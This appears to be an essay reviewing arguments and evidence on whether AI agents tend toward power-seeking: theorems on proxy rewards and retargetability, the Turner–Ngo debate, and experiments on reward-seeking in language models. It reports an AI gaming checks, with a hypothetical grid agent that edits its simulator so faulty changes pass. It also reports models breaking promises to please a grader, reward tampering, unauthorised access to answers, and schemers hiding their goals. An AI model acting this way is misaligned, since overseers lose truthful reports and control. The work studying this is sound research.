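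This is an outcome that the designer rates very badly. It doesn't require anyone to have lost the ability to get what they want, as a catastrophe in Turner's sense does.

Theorem 1 gives a minimum amount of information about the true reward function that a proxy must carry if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold. Write v for the threshold and b for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, consider the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in, and let p be the highest of these probabilities. Then:

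> information in bits ≥ (1/p) · [ v·log₂(v/b) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ]

To see why, suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and that only one outcome in a thousand will be attainable. The designer has to write the proxy before knowing which ones. This is like sorting all the outcomes at random into a thousand boxes and later opening one of them. The agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the open box, so to be reliably safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in nearly every box. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so information about one box doesn't help with the next, and the designer needs separate information for each. The factor 1/p is the number of boxes, and the expression in square brackets is the amount of information needed per box.

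### How much information the theorem demands

With a threshold of 0.5 and a b of 0.01, the minimum information per box is 0.5·log₂(50) + 0.5·log₂(0.505), or about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome is attainable one time in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. This lower bound is hardly prohibitive, but it doesn't establish how much information would be enough.

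The result depends mainly on p. If the most attainable outcome can be reached one time in a trillion, the minimum rises to about 290 gigabytes. The baseline b matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Reducing b from 0.01 to one in a million raises the number of bits needed per box only from 2.3 to 9.

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts of information. In their example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is the whole record of what the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might have to list millions or billions of them. But picking out a safe outcome takes much less information than describing it in full. If one record in a billion is safe, about 30 bits are enough to pick one out, however long the records are. Picking one out would take terabytes only if safe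 outcomes were almost inconceivably rare.

They could reply that p is tiny in this example, since an agent can hardly ever bring about one exact record. That would make the bound enormous, but only because the theorem treats every record as a separate case. Under the independence assumption, two futures that differ by one line in a log file have unrelated values, so a designer's approval of one is no evidence that they would approve of the other. In real preferences, the values of such similar futures are related.

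Their Theorem 2 extends the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards between groups. p then becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that p could still be very small. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members.

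This seems doubtful for broad groups. Suppose people place about equal value on every future in which an AI leaves the world much as it found it. A capable agent could reach one of these futures in almost any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the minimum in the worked example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. A safe proxy might still be hard to write, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to think so.

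The theorem also assumes that the range of outcomes an agent can bring about is independent of what the designer values. This assumption is questionable too, because people formed their preferences in the world where the agent will act.

### Limiting capabilities

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is about agents that optimise less hard. The agent's objective is now λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour. It barely optimises when λ is near zero and behaves more like the unconstrained agent as λ grows. They prove that for any information budget, however small, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent beats contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

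The proof uses a proxy made from a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise has no systematic effect at first, so a little optimisation helps on average, but a lot of it favours outcomes that score well because of the noise. This is an existence result, so a designer can't use it to choose λ for their own proxy, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

### What this adds to the conjecture

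Where its assumptions hold, Theorem 1 supports a version of the frequency claim, because highly capable agents with under-specified goals do catastrophically badly on average. But the average doesn't establish how many goals lead to catastrophe, since expected performance could fall below the threshold because most proxies are bad or because a minority are terrible.

The theorem does not support the claim that power-seeking causes the catastrophe. The main theorems contain no measure of power, and the agent in them chooses a policy once and gets an outcome, without having to gather resources or defeat anybody. Power-seeking comes up only in the related-work section, where Marklund and colleagues list "the potential for advanced AI systems to seek and accumulate power" among the subjects of earlier research. In their model, the outcome is bad because nearly all outcomes are bad and the proxy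 is a poor guide to the exceptions. A defender of the conjecture can plausibly reply that reaching such unusual outcomes in the real world would require a great deal of power, but that claim is not part of the theorem.

Theorem 3 also can't show whether power-seeking is what makes the outcome catastrophic. Its penalty discourages every departure from the default, including all power-seeking, so if the penalty prevented a catastrophe, that would not show which departures were dangerous. A test of the causal claim would have to restrict only the agent's gains in power.

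One of their hypothetical examples suggests how such a test might go wrong. A coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Turner's example of a mismanaged power grid was an accident, but here the proxy rewards the dangerous changes. The agent also needs no more power than the utility gave it at the start.

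### Krakovna's doubt about the division

The causal claim depends on a division between catastrophes that a goal rewards directly, as an evil goal does, and catastrophes that happen because the goal rewards gaining power. Turner wrote only that there "seems to be" such a dichotomy, and Krakovna's intuitions differed from his on this point.

A commenter on the forum raised a related worry, without being sure it was the one Krakovna had in mind. To protect people, we want to limit how much an AI changes their ability to get what they want. But the AI's reward function differs from theirs, or there would be no problem, so the commenter asked why restraining the AI's pursuit of its own reward should protect people's pursuit of theirs. The commenter's tentative answer was that both depend on how much power the AI has. If the AI's power stays low, everyone else can do about as well as they would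 have without the AI. This answer nearly assumes the causal claim, so it can't serve as evidence for it.

The paperclip-maker, the standard example of a catastrophe through power, shows why the division is hard to draw. The machine gains power when it seizes steelworks, but when it melts down the last tractors for paperclips, it is collecting its reward and can do less afterwards. If people starve as a result, the goal directly rewarded melting down the tractors, although it gave no reward for the starvation itself.

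The counterfactual reading of the causal claim still holds here if the machine had to seize power to reach the tractors. It fails if people had already put the machine in charge of the steelworks and the farms, because limiting further gains in power would not prevent the catastrophe. The causal claim is therefore most plausible for agents that start with little control.

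## Whether results about optimal policies apply to trained AI systems

The conjecture and most of the theorems behind it concern optimal policies, but developers don't train optimal policies in practice. They adjust a neural network in small steps and stop when it performs well enough. The conjecture matters in practice only if the resulting system resembles an optimal agent in the relevant respects, and Turner has become much less sure that it does.

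### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem in a forum discussion after Turner published his first theorems. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental drives. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals yet, trained on a random reward function, probably would acquire such drives. A randomly initialised network trained on the same reward would probably get stuck in a mediocre habit and never form anything like a goal. Developers also choose the rewards during training, so they might end up with intelligent agents that lack large-scale ambition.

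Ngo thought the focus on optimal policies was misguided altogether. If evolution had found the optimal policy for humans, we would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help predict what people actually do. Ngo also knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

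Turner compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a spherical cow rolling downhill, and he likened Ngo's reply to complaining that real cows aren't spheres. He wanted to start with the simple model and then ask which of its differences from reality mattered. Ngo answered that this model gave the cow infinite weight, so it predicted that the cow would swallow the surrounding spacetime.

Turner had a stronger argument than the one about the cow. Suppose the laws of physics granted godhood to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would perform it, but a real agent would never find it, so we learn nothing useful from the optimal policy in this case. Shutdown is different, because an agent that is intelligent but not optimal can work out that it will achieve little once it is off. This is a good reason to expect some of the theorems to carry over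 to agents that plan towards goals, but it doesn't answer Ngo's further doubt about whether training produces such agents. Networks might, for example, learn to follow rules much more readily than to pursue outcomes.

Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening was "a serious error". He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its planning, but not about the reward function used to train it.

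Ngo also worried about power-seeking, but his reasons don't depend on optimal policies. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The reward it earned would reinforce those goals, and after deployment it would seek power more directly.

### Reward and what a system learns from it

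In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximise reward, but the equations describe something more modest. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the system takes an action a in situation s, receives a reward r, and the algorithm then updates the network:

> change in parameters = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

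Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α is a fixed step size. The reward only scales the step. Modern versions use the reward minus the expected reward. If a robot earns reward for picking up rubbish, the update strengthens whatever led it to recognise, approach and bin the rubbish. The robot may come to value clean floors, or the act of binning, without valuing the reward signal.

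An agent trained on the game CoinRun illustrates the difference. It earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The conjecture treats reward functions as goals, the misconception Turner warns about in his notice at the top of the post. The frequency claim can still be restated in terms of the goals that training instils, but then we can't work out how common dangerous goals are by counting reward functions.

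The pseudonymous writer gwern, who prompted the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, disputes Turner's argument and maintains that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. A similar dispute arose in the comments on Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* over AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible moves and using a network to evaluate positions. Turner argued that the search mostly optimises the network's learned evaluations, which may only be correlated with reward. A commenter replied that a long enough search reaches the real ends of games, so errors in the network's evaluations stop mattering and the program optimises the true reward. The answer seems to depend on how much the program's choices are determined by the search rather than the network, and could differ between systems.

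Another commenter defended studying the optimal case, arguing that if an AI would be dangerous even when learning works perfectly, it would be strange to count on imperfect learning to make it safe. This is a good reason to treat the theorems as a warning. But the departures from optimality may not be random, since a language model starts by imitating human text, which could push its goals in a consistent direction.

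### Power-seeking without optimal policies

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the earlier theorems that requires "retargetability" instead of optimal behaviour. Retargetability roughly means that changing an agent's settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision-making procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if every setting of its parameters that makes A likelier than B can be shuffled in n ways that each make B likelier than A. The shuffled settings must all be allowed and must all differ from one another, even when they come from different original settings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for such a procedure, at least n times as many settings make B likelier as make A likelier within every family of settings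 that differ only by shuffling. The proof extends the swapping argument from the 2021 paper by matching each setting that makes A likelier with n different settings that make B likelier.

A satisficer is an agent that picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose it must choose between shutdown and three other end states, worth 10, 8, 1 and 0 in some order. If only 10 is good enough, the agent shuts down in the 6 of 24 possible orders that make shutdown worth 10, and stays on in the other 18. In each of those 6 orders, swapping the value of shutdown with that of any of the other three end states makes the agent stay on, so the agent is 3-retargetable.

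If a utility of 8 is also good enough, shutdown is acceptable in 12 orders, and the agent chooses it half the time in those orders. Averaged over all 24 orders, it still shuts down a quarter of the time, the same as an agent that always takes the best outcome. The theorem also covers agents that choose the worst outcome, and any other procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

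An agent that always does the same thing isn't retargetable. Turner also excludes pure imitation, because a system that copies demonstrations will copy them whatever utility function we write down. Competence also matters, since a Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies, while one who picks a final screen at random and is able to reach it usually has to stay alive to get there.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere does not change its behavior. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms will fetch a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable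 and therefore produce more power-seeking. If so, the fact that a weak agent does not seek power is poor evidence that a stronger one won't.

The theorem applies to training as well as planning, provided that shuffling the rewards redirects the trained system in the required way. But it gives every shuffled setting equal weight, so Thorstad's objection about values that an agent might have had, but doesn't, still applies.

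### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether power-seeking is still common among the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goals as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in every state it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, these include "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

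They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and assume that nothing it can reach from there appeared in training. Behaviour in training therefore does not constrain the rewards of these new states, and shuffling those rewards always gives another compatible goal. They prove that the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, where n is the number of new states that the agent values enough and can reach and keep returning to. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

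"Enough" means that the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, is greater than 1. Suppose the agent arrives at a state on the tenth turn and stays there forever. The discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which is about 0.7 when γ = 0.8 and 3.9 when γ = 0.9, so the state meets the threshold only for the more patient agent. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that meets the threshold. If shutdown was the best choice before the swap, it isn't afterwards, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly.

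This result depends partly on how the model assigns rewards. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly, and no reward is negative. An agent that received a negative reward every turn might well prefer to shut down. Krakovna and Kramar list non-negative rewards among their assumptions, along with a high discount rate, a finite environment and a complete break between the training states and the new ones.

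They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks it at random from the compatible set. The conclusion depends mostly on this last assumption. In this model, an agent trained to accept shutdown in thousands of situations carries none of that training over to the next one, although it would be natural to expect some to carry over. Tarsney argues more generally that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments provide only limited support for instrumental convergence.

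### Turner's case against counting

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner rejected this style of argument, including his own use of it. He wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited the 2021 and 2022 papers.

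The post mainly criticises the argument that most goals compatible with good behaviour in training belong to "schemers", systems that behave well only to gain power later. Turner borrows a reply from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of the possible sums. Countless functions fit the sample perfectly, but the share of them that also get even half of the remaining sums right is too small to compute with standard software. Trained networks get new sums right, although counting functions would lead us to expect them to fail.

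This reply also undermines Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a compatible goal at random. But it doesn't show that learned goals are safe, since the CoinRun agent also generalised, but to a goal other than reaching the coin.

Turner limited his argument to language models that developers train on text and then adjust lightly using human feedback. A commenter asked about training a system for a very long time, on varied tasks, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that this could be dangerous, since developers who train a system to act as an agent may well succeed, but he said it still wasn't obvious that catastrophe would follow by default. This case matters more now than it did in 2024, because laboratories have greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning.

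In a September 2024 note, Turner wrote that he no longer felt "that doomy" about technical alignment and that his remaining worry was mostly about misuse. The 2024 post had already listed related dangers, such as states misusing AI, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and people telling AI agents to carry out large projects.

Turner has also since revised his 2022 essay, in which he had argued that reward-seeking would have to begin early in training, before a system knew what reward was. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning starts, so he withdrew that argument and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did before. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward a system's main aim. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards tampering with its own reward function. The model tampered with it in far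 fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

### Evidence from language models

If trained systems do pursue reward, the reward function is closer to their goal than Turner suggests, and theorems about maximising it become more relevant. Whether they do is hard to test, because a system that seeks the grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

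Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set it is the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that involved no safety training:

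| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The absolute rates are less informative because all the documents discuss honesty, which may have made the models more honest in general. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots also tended to follow the grader more on programming style, while their choices between other authorities changed little. This is good evidence that the run made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader's preferences.

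The o3 snapshot's behavior falls short of the reward-seeking that Turner predicts won't happen. He requires a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 snapshot completed its task and didn't interfere with the signal. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. The second would be closer to the power-seeking agent in the conjecture.

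The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that such training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

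Other recent work asks why a trait would spread during training when nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

> change in how common a trait is = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others average 0.4. If training scales each answer's frequency in proportion to its reward, the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%, even if the trait contributes nothing to success. In a toy experiment, a trait that was merely correlated with good actions became more common, one with a negative correlation became rarer, and one that never appeared could not spread.

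Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, so that researchers can test arguments about them quantitatively. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to suggest that varied training favours reward-seeking, because a model can use the same reasoning on every task. An inclination to gather resources or access could spread in the same way if it helped on many tasks. This route to power-seeking would require neither optimal policies nor random goals, but it would depend on training tasks in which gaining power is possible and rewarded.

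A test of the conjecture itself would need an agent with a known unaligned goal, a serious loss to other people, and a comparison run in which gaining power is useless or blocked. The promise experiment partly meets the first condition, because the grader's wishes conflict with the developers' in the documents. But the harm is a broken promise in a simulated task, and the model needed no additional power to cause it. Højmark and colleagues also mention a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. This is closer to power-seeking, since the model acquired something it could use to score well. However, it is a single incident in which nobody suffered a serious loss, and there was no comparison run in which the answers were useless.
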